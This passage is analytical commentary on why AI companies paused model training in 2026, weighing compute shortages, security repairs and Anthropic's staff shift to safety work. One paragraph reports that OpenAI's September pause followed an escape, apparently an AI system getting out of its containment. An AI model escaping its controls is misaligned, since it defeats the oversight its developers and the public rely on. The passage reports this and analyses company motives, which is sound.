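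A shortage of computing power can also give a company a reason to pause. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra was so high in September that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. When chips are scarce, pausing a training run can free some of them for paying customers. The company loses time on its next model but earns more from its current one, so the length of a pause may exaggerate what the company gave up.

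The need for security repairs probably explains the pauses best. OpenAI's September pause followed an escape and ended once the company had fixed the flaws it found. A factory owner who shuts down a leaking machine for eleven days may care about his neighbours, but he would also do it to protect the factory. All four pauses that began before November followed this pattern to some degree, so they aren't enough to distinguish concern for the public from ordinary prudence.

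Anthropic's delay differs from the other pauses because, according to Amodei, no incident caused it. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. This makes it the most informative pause of the year, but it is a single case, and the evidence for its cause is mostly the account of Amodei, who ordered the delay.

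Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. If a rival released a much stronger model before then and Anthropic still extended the delay, competition would look less decisive than it does now. If Anthropic resumed on time while METR was reporting serious unfinished work, its critics would have better evidence than the 2026 pauses have given them.
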